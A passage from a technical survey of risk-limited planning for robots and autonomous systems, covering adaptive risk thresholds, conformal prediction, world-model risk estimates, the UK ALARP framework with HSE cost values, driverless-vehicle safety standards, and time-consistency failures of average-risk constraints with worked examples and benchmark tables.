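Here η is a small step size. The search then keeps Δ between the lowest and highest risk estimates for the actions tried so far, and never applies a threshold below Δ₀. If the target is 1 per cent and the available actions have estimated risks of 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the threshold rises to at least 20 per cent, so that at least one action qualifies.

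The ConstrainedZero rule can raise its risk threshold, so it no longer sets a hard limit on risk. It resembles the rule of Brázdil and colleagues, which raises the limit to the lowest risk their search can find. But the ConstrainedZero rule can raise the threshold even when a safe action is available, because it responds to the latest estimate and does not check whether any action meets the target.

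ConstrainedZero's rule for updating its risk threshold, Δ, comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), whose theorem is about how often a value exceeds a threshold over a long sequence. The upward and downward steps balance when the fraction of risk estimates above Δ equals the target, Δ₀. If nearly all the estimates are around 30 per cent, Δ settles near 30 per cent, even with a target of 1 per cent. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that missions will fail only 1 per cent of the time.

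*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) states the theorem for updates without clipping, whereas ConstrainedZero clips its threshold to the range of estimates. With ConstrainedZero's step size of 0.00001 and a 1 per cent target, the theorem's error bound after T updates is about 99,000 ÷ T, so it does not exclude any frequency for the first 100,000 updates. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold may lead to deviations from the target.

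The fixed threshold may have done so badly because the published selection rule gives every action that exceeds it a score of zero. If no action qualifies, all the scores are equal, and the planner cannot identify the least dangerous one. The paper does not test this explanation. A fixed limit with a proper fallback for such cases might have done much better.

### Guarantees from a finite sample

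Planners often calculate safety margins from an estimated average as if it were exact. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) shows that this can give a 50 per cent chance of breaking the limit. If the planner sets its margin exactly at the limit, the margin is too small whenever the estimate errs on the unsafe side, which happens half the time. Collecting more data makes the typical breach smaller but doesn't make a breach less likely.

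Their remedy is to widen the margin to allow for errors in the estimated mean and variance. The racing car from the earlier example needed a margin of 37 cm for a 0.01 per cent risk per step. If its engineers had estimated both quantities from 100 measurements, with 95 per cent confidence in each, the margin would be about 45 cm. The guarantee assumes that the measurements are independent, normally distributed and taken in the conditions in which the car will race, so measurements on a dry track provide no guarantee in the rain.

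### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not require errors to be normally distributed. Suppose engineers record 99 errors in a robot's predictions of where pedestrians will walk, and use the 95th smallest as a safety radius. The next error will fall within this radius with a probability of at least 95 per cent, as long as the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that its error is equally likely to have any rank among them. With n recorded cases, the lowest error rate this method can usefully guarantee is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a limit of 10⁻⁸ would require about 100 million cases.

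A related method controls the average of a chosen loss. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (Iqbal and Kumar, 2026) applies it to simulated walking robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. Each robot tries two fairly safe movements, and a model uses the results to predict its chance of success on more dangerous ground. The planner picks the fastest route whose predicted chance of success is high enough, or rejects the mission if no route qualifies. Iqbal and Kumar set the safety margin using 100 other damaged robots, with a target of 5 per cent.

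The target limits the average share of missions on which the planner selects an infeasible route, meaning one with a measured success rate below 70 per cent. It does not limit falls. Declined missions count as zero loss, so a planner could decline 90 per cent of its missions, choose an infeasible route on half of the rest and still meet the target. It is therefore more useful to compare how many missions each planner declines. On the four-legged robot, planners with predictions for each route or type of terrain declined 7 to 8 per cent, while one that had learned only which route to choose declined about 32 per cent.

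The guarantee also holds on average over calibration sets. In one test on the two-legged robot, the rate reached 5.8 per cent. Iqbal and Kumar state that the guarantee does not cover new combinations of terrain or robots more badly damaged than those used for calibration.

### When conditions change

Calibration data can become outdated for reasons outside the planner's control. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms, and concludes that a planner cannot simply reuse its old data after such changes. A robust version of conformal prediction widens the safety margin to cover a specified amount of change, but the method can fail if the actual change is greater.

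A planner can also cause the shift. If it keeps further from pedestrians, they may walk differently, in which case the errors recorded under the old policy no longer apply. Recalibrating changes the safety radius, which changes the policy again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles this by updating the policy in stages, with a margin for the change in behaviour each update may cause. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives conditions under which repeated recalibration converges. Both methods depend on assumptions about how strongly people respond to the robot.

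Adaptive conformal methods make no assumption about the distribution shift, but their guarantee is weaker. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes their coverage as an average over the stream of data, so a long run of good predictions can make up for a bad stretch.

A planner can test each policy against a set of possible models, instead of adjusting a single model, and use the highest risk it finds. On the upper Cliff World route, it could consider every slip probability up to 5 in 100,000. The highest risk, 3p², would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the route would stay within the 10⁻⁸ limit even if the exact slip probability were unknown. This approach fails if the true model is outside the set. A very large set avoids that problem but may leave no acceptable policy.

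### World models as risk estimators

A world model is a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions, often from camera images. It usually compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change. This lets a robot estimate the risk of actions for which nobody has written equations. But such a system enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment, as *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) acknowledges of its own planner.

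The latent state may leave out information that safety depends on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something the system needs to know to act safely. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle, which could be empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

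Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to set a threshold for each model, aiming to allow at most about 12 per cent of the movements that would cause a spill. The threshold was a predicted probability of 0.02 for the camera model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

| Model | Full bottle: poured | Empty bottle: poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

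Pouring was a failure if the bottle was full and harmless if it was empty. Calibration made the two models equally safe in these trials, but the camera model was safe only because it rejected almost every action, since it still could not distinguish the full bottle from the empty one.

A common way to detect an unreliable prediction is to train several models and check whether their predictions differ. This does not help if they all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal trained a world model for a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The models' predictions continued to agree until the car crashed. Their method uses recent prediction errors to set a distance, forms a set of latent states within that distance of the prediction, and judges an action by the worst state in the set.

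Their theorem limits how often the true state falls outside this set. With the settings they used for a simulated robot arm, the limit is 47 per cent of the steps in a 100-step run, if new runs resemble the calibration runs. They say the method offers no formal safety guarantee, although it greatly reduced failures in their experiments.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) separates risk as an objective from risk as a hard constraint. A learned world model ranks actions, but a fixed safety check with no learned parameters decides which are admissible, and only that check carries a guarantee. The paper found no surveyed system that combined learned screening with such a check and also reported whether its risk estimates were calibrated.

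In the delivery example, a fixed check that put E's risk at 12 would reject E even if the learned model put it at 2. The check would still have to be right about the hazards it covers, and it would not correct the learned model's errors about options within the limit. For example, if the learned model wrongly put D's risk at 1, the planner would still prefer D to C.

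## Choosing among acceptably safe policies

After the planner rejects plan E, the delivery company has four plans within its risk limit, and none is both safer and cheaper than another. The company has to decide how much a reduction in risk is worth. It can do this before planning (a priori), usually by fixing the weights of a weighted sum, or after planning (a posteriori), once it knows which policies are available. Eastwood and colleagues choose after planning. They hold that risk should still be considered at that stage, and they first use it there to choose a policy.

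If a planner returns the whole Pareto front, the company can see how much the weight it gives to risk could change before it would choose a different policy. It can also choose again with a new weight without repeating the search. However, the search has to find several good policies instead of one.

### ALARP and the three regions of risk

The York rule for this choice comes from ALARP, which originated in a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board. As quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the court required the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a measure that costs slightly more than its benefit is still required. HSE also quotes a judge's view that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

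HSE applies this test within its tolerability of risk framework, which divides risks into three regions. HSE's guideline figures refer to one person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Region | Annual risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits |
| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP |
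| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but reasonably practicable measures remain a duty |

HSE published the framework in 1988 and still relies on it, but is reviewing the ALARP guidelines it wrote for its inspectors in 2001.

Risk has the same two roles in the framework as in the York planner, and HSE explains why it needs both. A limit protects every individual, but regulators who rely on limits alone tend to plan for unrealistic worst cases and demand precautions that cost far too much. Weighing costs against benefits avoids this but sets no upper bound on risk. HSE therefore sets an upper limit and mainly compares costs with benefits below it. It also expects good practice in all three regions.

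The upper limit is seldom decisive by itself. In 1999/2000 the fatality rate in agriculture, forestry and related work was 1 in 12,984, about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. An employer in that industry could have let the risk grow tenfold without reaching the limit, so any pressure to reduce it had to come from the ALARP test. The limit is also slightly less strict than York's hard constraint, because HSE allows an activity in the unacceptable region to continue for exceptional reasons.

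### Putting a figure on gross disproportion

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns the legal test into arithmetic. A measure is not reasonably practicable if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The factor starts at 1 and rises with the risk, though HSE gives no fixed scale. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Preventing this expected harm over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. HSE thinks the factor is unlikely to exceed 10 here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

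That calculation uses a 2003 figure of £1,336,800 for preventing one death. The current figure in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* is £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. The York paper's ceiling of £5 million per life is about 2.2 times the current figure. For the delivery company, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of a death is therefore worth £2.26 at a factor of 1, and £5 at a factor of 2.2.

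### The York selection algorithm

Eastwood and colleagues give a short algorithm for choosing one policy from those that have passed the limit:

1. Sort the policies by risk, lowest first.
2. Take the first policy and the next one up, and calculate how much they differ in risk and in reward. For the delivery company, the difference in reward is the money saved by taking the riskier plan.
3. Apply a test, g, to the two differences.
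4. If g is true, return the safer policy of the pair and stop.
5. If g is false, move up one place and compare the next pair.
6. If g is never true, return the last policy, which has the highest risk.

The paper calls g the "grossly disproportionate" factor but does not define it, so a programmer might make the test true when the cost of staying safer is grossly disproportionate. At £5 per unit of risk, the algorithm would then wrongly accept the move from A to B and reject the move from B to C. Moving from A to B saves £3 and adds risk worth £5, so the cost of staying at A is not disproportionate, g is false and the algorithm moves on. Moving from B to C saves £12 and adds another £5 of risk, so g is true and the algorithm returns B.

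To agree with ALARP, g must be true when staying safer is *not* grossly disproportionate:

g is true if money saved ≤ v × added risk

Here v is the most the company must spend to remove one unit of risk, and it already includes the disproportion factor. With v at £5, choosing B over A would save only £3 but add risk valued at £5, so the algorithm returns A.

### Why it stops too early

Plan A is safer than ALARP requires. Choosing it over C costs £15 and removes two units of risk, a reduction worth £10. The algorithm never makes this comparison because it stops when it reaches B.

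With risk priced at £5 per unit, C has the lowest total of the four permitted plans. So the price and the limit together select C, whereas the price alone selected E and the limit alone selected D.

With the corrected g, the algorithm can only err by choosing a policy that is too cautious. It moves to a riskier policy only when that lowers the total, so every policy it has passed has a higher total than the one it returns, and any better policy must be further up the list. In this example, the algorithm gives the right answer when v is below £3 or above £7.50. Between those values it returns A instead of C, and the company spends £7.5 million for each death it can expect to avoid.

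An algorithm that starts with the riskiest permitted plan and works down can stop before it reaches the best one. Suppose v is £8. The algorithm would move from D to C, then stop, because B costs £12 more than C and removes only one unit of risk. But A is the best choice, because it costs £15 more than C and removes two units, which are worth £16.

The simplest fix is to calculate the total for every permitted policy and choose the lowest. Another is to run the York algorithm only after deleting any policy that, like B, lies above the line joining two others. Each step up the list then saves less per unit of risk than the step before, so once one step is not worth taking, no later step will be. The saving is £7.50 per unit from A to C and about 17p from C to D.

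Both repairs are awkward for the York case against weighted sums because, with a fixed value of v, the final choice is itself a weighted sum, applied only to policies within the limit. The limit excludes E, but no fixed value of v results in choosing B.

### When the price rises with the risk

HSE's disproportion factor is not fixed, however. If the company applies a factor of 1 to the first two units of risk and 10 to every unit after that, the first two units cost £2.26 each and the others £22.64 each.

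| Plan | Cost | Value of the risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £2.26 | £102.26 |
| B | £97 | £4.53 | £101.53 |
| C | £85 | £27.17 | £112.17 |
| D | £84 | £163.01 | £247.01 |

B now has the lowest total. The abrupt jump in the factor is artificial, but it shows what a company can gain by keeping the whole front until the end. A search guided by a fixed price would already have discarded B, as would the repair that deletes plans above the line.

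The York test cannot apply a rising factor, because g takes only the differences in risk and reward as inputs. It therefore treats a step from 1 to 2 units of risk the same as a step from 9 to 10. To apply a rising factor, g would also need the starting level of risk for each step.

The company also should not base its choice on the lowest total alone. HSE usually expects a sensitivity analysis, and warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. At £5 per unit, C ties with A if C's true risk is 4 instead of 3. C also loses to A if the disproportion factor is above about 3.3, even though the York paper's £5 million might suggest otherwise.

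HSE adds that a cost-benefit analysis is not an ALARP case on its own, and that a company cannot use one to avoid relevant good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. If drone operators normally keep away from school playgrounds and only plan A does so, the £15 saving would not justify choosing C. The York algorithm does not check for this, so engineers would have to limit the permitted plans to those that follow good practice.

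### Should an algorithm or an operator choose?

In Eastwood and colleagues' view, an autonomous system can apply the ALARP rule itself, while a planner that supports a human operator can present the alternatives and let the operator decide. A car that replans several times a second cannot wait for a person to decide. An algorithm also values risk the same way every time, whereas an operator may value it differently from one day to the next, or may have an incentive to choose the cheaper plan because they are responsible for the budget. However, an operator can notice something missing from the model, such as a crowd gathering under the route.

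Legal responsibility is the same under both arrangements. HSE places it primarily on the dutyholder, the person or organisation that creates the risk. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, notes that a court may ultimately decide whether a dutyholder has complied. The delivery company would therefore have to justify its value of v in either case, and saying that the algorithm chose it would be a poor defence.

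Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, raise the harder question of whose values the choice should reflect. They want the people affected to share the risks, costs and benefits fairly, and ask whether, when and how a learning system should consult them about a trade-off. This is rarely practical during a flight, so most consultation would have to happen when the company sets the risk limit and the weight given to risk in the objective.

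A reasonable compromise would be for people to set these figures in advance and for the algorithm to refer close decisions to an operator when there is time. A decision could count as close, for example, if doubling or halving the price would change the result. At £5, doubling the price changes the choice from C to A, so the operator would see both plans.

### Where risk limits come from

Risk limits can't be set by calculation alone. HSE describes the boundaries between its regions as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation", which reflects both people's values and what is practicable. It first developed the framework for nuclear power stations and later noted that applying it to other industries did not mean applying precisely the same limits.

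Public concern can also lead to stricter controls than one would expect from the number of deaths. Four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993. The historic risk of such deaths was low, but consultation showed that the public wanted tighter control, and licensing rules for adventure activities came into force in 1996.

A planner cannot use HSE's annual figures directly, because they describe the risk to one person over a year, while the planner estimates the risk to everyone from one mission. If the risks are small, the conversion is

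r = L ÷ (n × s)

where r is the limit for each mission, L is the annual limit for an individual, n is the number of missions a year and s is the share of each mission's risk that falls on the most exposed person. Suppose the company flies the same route 200 times a year, and a neighbour of the landing site bears a twentieth of the risk. With L at 1 in 10,000, r is 10 per million missions, the limit used throughout the delivery example.

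If the company doubled its flights to 400 a year, the limit would fall to 5 per million and D would no longer pass. A limit for each mission therefore depends on an accurate forecast of how often the system will be used. Under plan C, with 200 flights a year, the neighbour's annual risk would be about 1 in 33,000. That is in HSE's tolerable region, so the company would still have to show that the risk was ALARP.

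### Standards for driverless vehicles

Another way to define acceptable safety for road vehicles is to compare the machine with a human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer overall. The government began gathering evidence for the statement in June 2025, and at that time planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

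The second aim resembles the "positive risk balance" that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which requires automated driving to cause less harm than human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that this is necessary but argue that it is not sufficient.

Figures for deaths per billion miles can illustrate how these standards differ from ALARP. The human average in Britain was about 4.7 in 2024, according to the tables in the government's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report*. Suppose careful and competent drivers would average 3 on the same roads.

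- A vehicle with a rate of 4 would reduce deaths overall but would be less safe than a careful driver.
- A vehicle with a rate of 2 would meet both standards. If a better sensor could reduce the rate to 1 at a cost of £3 million per billion miles, ALARP would still require the sensor at a ceiling of £5 million per life.

ALARP thus still requires improvements after a vehicle has become safer than human drivers. But it depends on estimates of cost and on a price for risk. Standards based on human drivers require neither, but they do require a fair baseline, which is also hard to obtain. In the British figures, the death rate was 1.3 per billion miles on motorways and 6.3 on rural roads. A driverless lorry that kept to motorways and had a rate of 4 would have a lower death rate than the national average but would be about three times as deadly as the human drivers around it.

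The cars being compared must also have comparable equipment. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with a 10 per cent lower death rate than the human-driven fleet, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking. These cars are more dangerous when the computer drives than when a person does, but the benefit of the braking system hides this in the comparison with older cars. They call this a "risk subsidy". An ALARP assessment should expose it, because driving the same car manually is an obvious, lower-risk alternative.

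Being slightly safer than the average human driver may not satisfy the public either. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey which found that people might tolerate automated vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement. Survey answers are weak evidence, though, of what people will accept once they can use the vehicles.

### Money values and the people who bear the risk

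Many people object to putting a price on life. The usual reply is that v is the price of a small reduction in risk, not the sum for which anyone would agree to die, and that every decision about safety spending implies such a price. The British government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends explicit, evidence-based values because they make decisions more consistent. Such values can justify more spending on some risks and less on others.

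That reply supports stating a price but does not show that any particular figure is right. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* notes that the British method for valuing lost output had not changed since 1993, and that the method for estimating what people would pay to reduce risk had not changed since 1997. HSE describes its own estimates as considerably uncertain and recommends testing whether a different value would change the result.

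The choice of plan also depends on whose losses the price includes. Of the £2,264,000 that HSE attributes to a fatal accident at work, the victim bears about £2,012,000 and the government £140,900. Employers bear £111,200, or about 5 per cent. A delivery company that counted only the employers' share would value a unit of risk at 11p and choose plan D. HSE says that such partial figures are not normally suitable for judging whether a measure is worthwhile to society.

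Even a price that includes everyone's losses does not reflect who bears the risk. In 2024, pedestrians in Britain had 4.5 times as many reported casualties per mile travelled as car occupants. In England, the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods had 11.8 per cent of road casualties and the least deprived tenth had 6.8 per cent. A new system could reduce total casualties while widening these differences. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The public may well reject such a vehicle even though it saves 900 lives overall.

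HSE sets limits on the risk to individuals as well as weighing total risk. In an older circular on ALARP decisions, it told its inspectors to consider the hypothetical people at greatest risk, including people off site. Suppose the delivery company's plan C passes so close to one house that a resident bears half its risk. With 200 flights a year, that person's annual risk would be about 1 in 3,300, three times the limit for the public, even though C's total risk is well below 10 per million missions. The company would have to reject C or move the route away from the house.

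The York model could accommodate this if its designer set separate risk limits for passengers, pedestrians and the most exposed resident. The planner would then reject a policy that protected most people by endangering a few. However, the search would be larger and would require risk estimates for each group, which are harder to obtain than a single total because each group suffers fewer accidents.

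## Why a limit met at the start can be broken later

When the delivery company approves a plan, it compares the plan's risk with the limit once, before departure. That risk is an average over everything that might happen on the way. During the flight, the drone observes which of those things happen, and the risk of the rest of the plan may then be far above the limit.

The earlier example of a drone that may encounter wind has this problem. Under a limit of 10 deaths per million missions, the optimal policy flew fast on 80 per cent of windy missions. Once the wind rises on one of those missions, the risk is ten times the limit, although flying slowly would keep it within the limit. The policy is permissible only because calm missions bring down the average risk across all missions.

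### Time consistency

A policy is time-consistent if it is still the best permissible policy when the system reaches later steps. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) requires the rest of the policy to be optimal at every stage, given the history so far. Alexander Shapiro gave a related definition in 2009, under which an optimal decision should not depend on scenarios that the decision-maker already knows cannot happen.

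An MDP without constraints always has a time-consistent optimal policy. This follows from Bellman's principle of optimality. Suppose an optimal policy reached some state y, and there was a better way to continue from y. The planner could switch to it at y without changing the runs that don't reach y. This would improve the total from the start, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

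This argument fails when the limit is on an average. The switch at y still leaves the other runs unchanged, but all the runs share one limit, and extra risk at y can push the average over it. What the system may do at y therefore depends on what happens in runs that never reach y. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by writing the value of the best permissible policy as a function of the limit and the starting distribution.

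Limits on failure probability have the same weakness, because a failure probability is also an average over runs. Schmid and colleagues point out that a mission-wide limit depends on the whole trajectory, so standard dynamic programming does not apply directly. They redefine the state to make the problem solvable, but the limit still applies to the average over all runs from the initial state.

*Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that even consistent preferences guarantee a time-consistent policy only when the optimal policy is unique. If several policies tie at the start, the planner may pick one that is worse than the others later.

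### Haviv's example

Moshe Haviv published a small example of the problem in 1996, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses it in detail. A system starts in state x. Half the time it enters a group of states, chain 1, that it can never leave. Otherwise it moves to state y, where it makes its only decision, between actions a and b. Each action leads to another group of states that the system can never leave.

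| Where the system ends up | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|
| Chain 1, with no choice | $0 | 0.2 |
| Chain 2, after action a | $10 | at most 0.05 |
| Chain 3, after action b | $20 | 0.1 |

The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. A policy that chooses b has an expected share of

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

so the planner must choose a. If the system had started at y, b would have been within the limit, with a share of 0.1 and twice the reward of a. By the time the system reaches y, it can no longer enter chain 1. The bad outcomes it might have had there still count against b.

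### The lottery winner

In Haviv's example the average makes the system too cautious, but Chong and colleagues also give an example in which it makes a person reckless. Someone wants to be broke for no more than 30 per cent of the time in expectation. They have a small chance, ε, of winning a lottery. If they lose, they can either go without a yacht or buy one, which would leave them broke 40 per cent of the time. If they win, they can save the money or squander it.

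The yacht would break the limit, so a person who loses does without it and, according to the paper's formula, is broke 20 per cent of the time. That is less than the limit allows, and the unused part passes to the winner. The limit for a winner becomes

(0.3 − (1 − ε) × 0.2) ÷ ε

With a 1 per cent chance of winning, the winner's limit is 10.2, or 1,020 per cent. Nobody can be broke more than 100 per cent of the time, so the limit has no effect on the winner. Even if squandering left every winner permanently broke, the average would be 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.208. Chong and colleagues say that squandering is optimal whenever the chance of winning, ε, is below 1 in 11. By the same formula, the winner's limit already rules nothing out once ε falls to 1 in 8.

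A limit on average risk gives people less protection in rarer situations. Suppose the limit is 10 deaths per million missions, and a delivery policy has a risk of 8 per million in ordinary conditions. If the policy were also certain to kill someone in a situation that arises on one mission in a million, its total risk would be about 9 per million, which is still within the limit.

### Stochastic self-destruction

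In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Ho, Becker and colleagues found the same problem in planning with imperfect sensors. Their example is a rover that must reach the end of one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50 per cent chance of being rocky, and rocks damage the wheels, at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's expected total cost must not exceed 5.

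The rover's sensor reports the terrain correctly 80 per cent of the time. If it reports rock in tunnel A, the probability of rock rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of entering rises to 8. If it reports clear ground, the probability falls to 0.2 and the expected cost to 2. The two reports are equally likely, so a policy of always entering tunnel A has an expected cost at the start of

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5

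This meets the limit, and tunnel A has the higher reward, so the optimal policy enters tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. In half of all runs, the rover enters with an expected cost of 8, even though it could have stayed within the limit by taking tunnel B. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

They attribute the behaviour to how the problem is formulated, so a better algorithm for the same problem would not remove it. Banning random choices would not remove it either, because always entering tunnel A is a deterministic policy.

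A defender of averages could reply that this is not a problem. In a simplified version of the cave, taking a detour at the start earns a reward of 10 and always causes 5 units of damage. Always entering tunnel A earns 12 with the same average damage. An operator who has a thousand cheap rovers and cares about damage only in total should prefer tunnel A.

As with the random choice between delivery plans, the reply is weaker if the limit is meant to protect a particular rover or person. If an operator has only one rover, damage avoided in other possible runs does not make up for actual damage to its wheels.

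### Four possible repairs

Researchers have proposed several ways to apply a limit after the system has started. The table shows what each would permit in the three examples.

| The limit applies to | Haviv's system at y | Lottery winner | Rover that sees rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains of the original average | Only a passes | May squander | May enter tunnel A |
| Every possible run | No policy passes | Must save | Must avoid tunnel A |
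| Only what present decisions control | b passes | Must save | Must avoid tunnel A |
| Every reachable belief | No policy passes | Must save | Must avoid tunnel A |

Chong and colleagues first show that the original policy remains optimal if the planner changes the limit to account for the other runs. If the system reaches y with probability p, and the original limit is L, the new limit at y is

(L − (1 − p) × the average in the other runs) ÷ p

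In Haviv's example, the new limit is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 0.05, so a is still the right action. For the rover that has seen rock, the new limit is (5 − 0.5 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = 8, which equals the expected cost of entering tunnel A. The policy is now consistent only because the limit was changed to fit it.

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* gives a similar construction for risk measures. If no other policy is uniformly better than a given policy, one can build a series of risk measures under which the given policy is time-consistent. Time consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe.

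Threshold UCT, the tree-search planner described earlier, also adjusts its limit to preserve the original average. After each outcome, it sets the new limit to the expected cost that the plan had assigned to that outcome. In the cave, a limit of 5 becomes 8 after a report of rock and 2 after a report of clear ground. Kurečka and colleagues designed the rule so that the cost just incurred plus the new limit never exceeds the old limit on average, according to the planner's estimates. A 50/50 gamble with a cost of 10 for losing therefore uses up 5 units of the limit even if the system wins.

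Earlier planners did not update the limit correctly. RAMCP could raise it so high that it effectively stopped constraining the plan, while CC-POMCP could set a limit that no policy could meet. Threshold UCT corrects both errors, but it would still send the rover into tunnel A after a report of rock.

Haviv proposed applying the limit to every possible run instead of to the average. In a second lottery example, where only a winner can afford a yacht, this sensibly permits the purchase after a win and forbids it after a loss. But in Haviv's original problem no policy meets the limit, because half of all runs enter chain 1, where the share of time in bad states is 0.2. The rover would also have to avoid tunnel A even after a report of clear ground, because any chance of rock, however small, would make a cost of 10 possible.

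Chong and colleagues prefer to apply limits only to the consequences of decisions. The system at y has no control over chain 1, so they would drop the limit for that chain and keep it for chains 2 and 3. Action b then meets the limit, with a share of 0.1. However, the average from x is 0.15, so the designer has given up the original limit. That is reasonable if the purpose is to judge the decision at y, but not if the limit protects someone who is also affected by the outcome of chain 1.

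A new limit for each decision also lets costs add up over a mission, as the York planner's separate check on each action does.

### A limit at every reachable belief

Ho and colleagues' own repair deducts past costs and checks the remaining limit at every belief the policy can reach. Let h be the history of actions and observations, L the original limit and C(b, a) the expected cost of taking action a with belief b. The remaining limit, d, starts at L and changes after each action:

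d(hₜ₊₁) = (d(hₜ) − C(bₜ, aₜ)) ÷ γ

In a recursively constrained POMDP, the expected cost of following the policy from each step onward must be at most d(hₜ). A policy that meets this condition at every step is called "admissible".

Suppose the rover has a limit of 5 and first crosses gravel at an expected cost of 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), the remaining limit is 4. If the sensor then reports rock in tunnel A, the expected cost of entering is 8, so the rule forbids it. If the sensor reports clear ground, the expected cost is 2, so the rover may enter and has 2 units left.

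The rule deducts those 2 units whether or not the wheels hit a rock, because it uses the expected damage at the time of the decision. The rover can still suffer 10 units of damage, but only when it did not know the rock was there. Ho and colleagues see this as a compromise between limiting the average over all runs and limiting the worst case.

Discounting weakens the protection. With γ at 0.95, the remaining limit after the gravel is (5 − 1) ÷ 0.95, or 4.21. If the rover instead incurred no cost for 14 steps, its limit would rise from 5 to 10.25, which would let it enter a tunnel that was certain to be rocky. A designer who wants equal protection throughout a mission therefore needs γ to be very close to 1. In the simplified cave, Ho and colleagues set it within a millionth of 1.

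The recursive limit restores Bellman's principle if the planner treats the remaining limit as part of the state. It also removes the need for random choices, because each possible result of a coin toss has to meet the limit by itself and the planner can pick the one with the highest reward. The same requirement rules out the mixture of delivery plans C and E.

The main drawback of a recursive limit is that it may leave a problem without a solution. Haviv's example concerns long-run shares of time and Ho and colleagues' formula applies to accumulated costs, but the same kind of check would reject every policy in Haviv's example as soon as the system entered chain 1. A planner with a recursive limit therefore needs a rule for what to do when no policy meets it.

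### How the recursive limit performs

Ho and colleagues wrote an algorithm called ARCS to find admissible policies. It first calculates a policy with the lowest expected cost it can find. It then builds a tree of possible beliefs, each with its remaining limit, and removes any branch where even the lowest possible cost would exceed that limit. The rover follows the low-cost policy once it reaches the end of the tree.

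They compared ARCS with several methods that limit only the average from the start. One of these, CGCP, finds nearly optimal policies. A second version, CGCP-CL, makes a new plan at every step, using the current belief and remaining limit. The tests included:

- the simplified cave;
- Tiger, in which an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and pays 1 each time it listens for more information;
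- RockSample, in which a rover on a grid decides which rocks to sample;
- Tunnels, which has three tunnels with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and respective chances of rock of 80, 40 and 0 per cent.

Each method had 300 seconds to plan, or 300 seconds per action for CGCP-CL. Each policy ran 1,000 times in simulation, except for CGCP-CL, which ran 100 times because it was slow. A run counts as a violation if the remaining limit falls below zero.

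| Problem | CGCP: violations | CGCP: reward | Replanning: violations | Replanning: reward | ARCS: violations | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Tiger, limit 3 | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | 0% | −5.75 |
| RockSample, 201 states | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 0% | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 3,201 states | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 0% | 11.77 |
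| RockSample, 12,545 states | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 0% | 6.61 |
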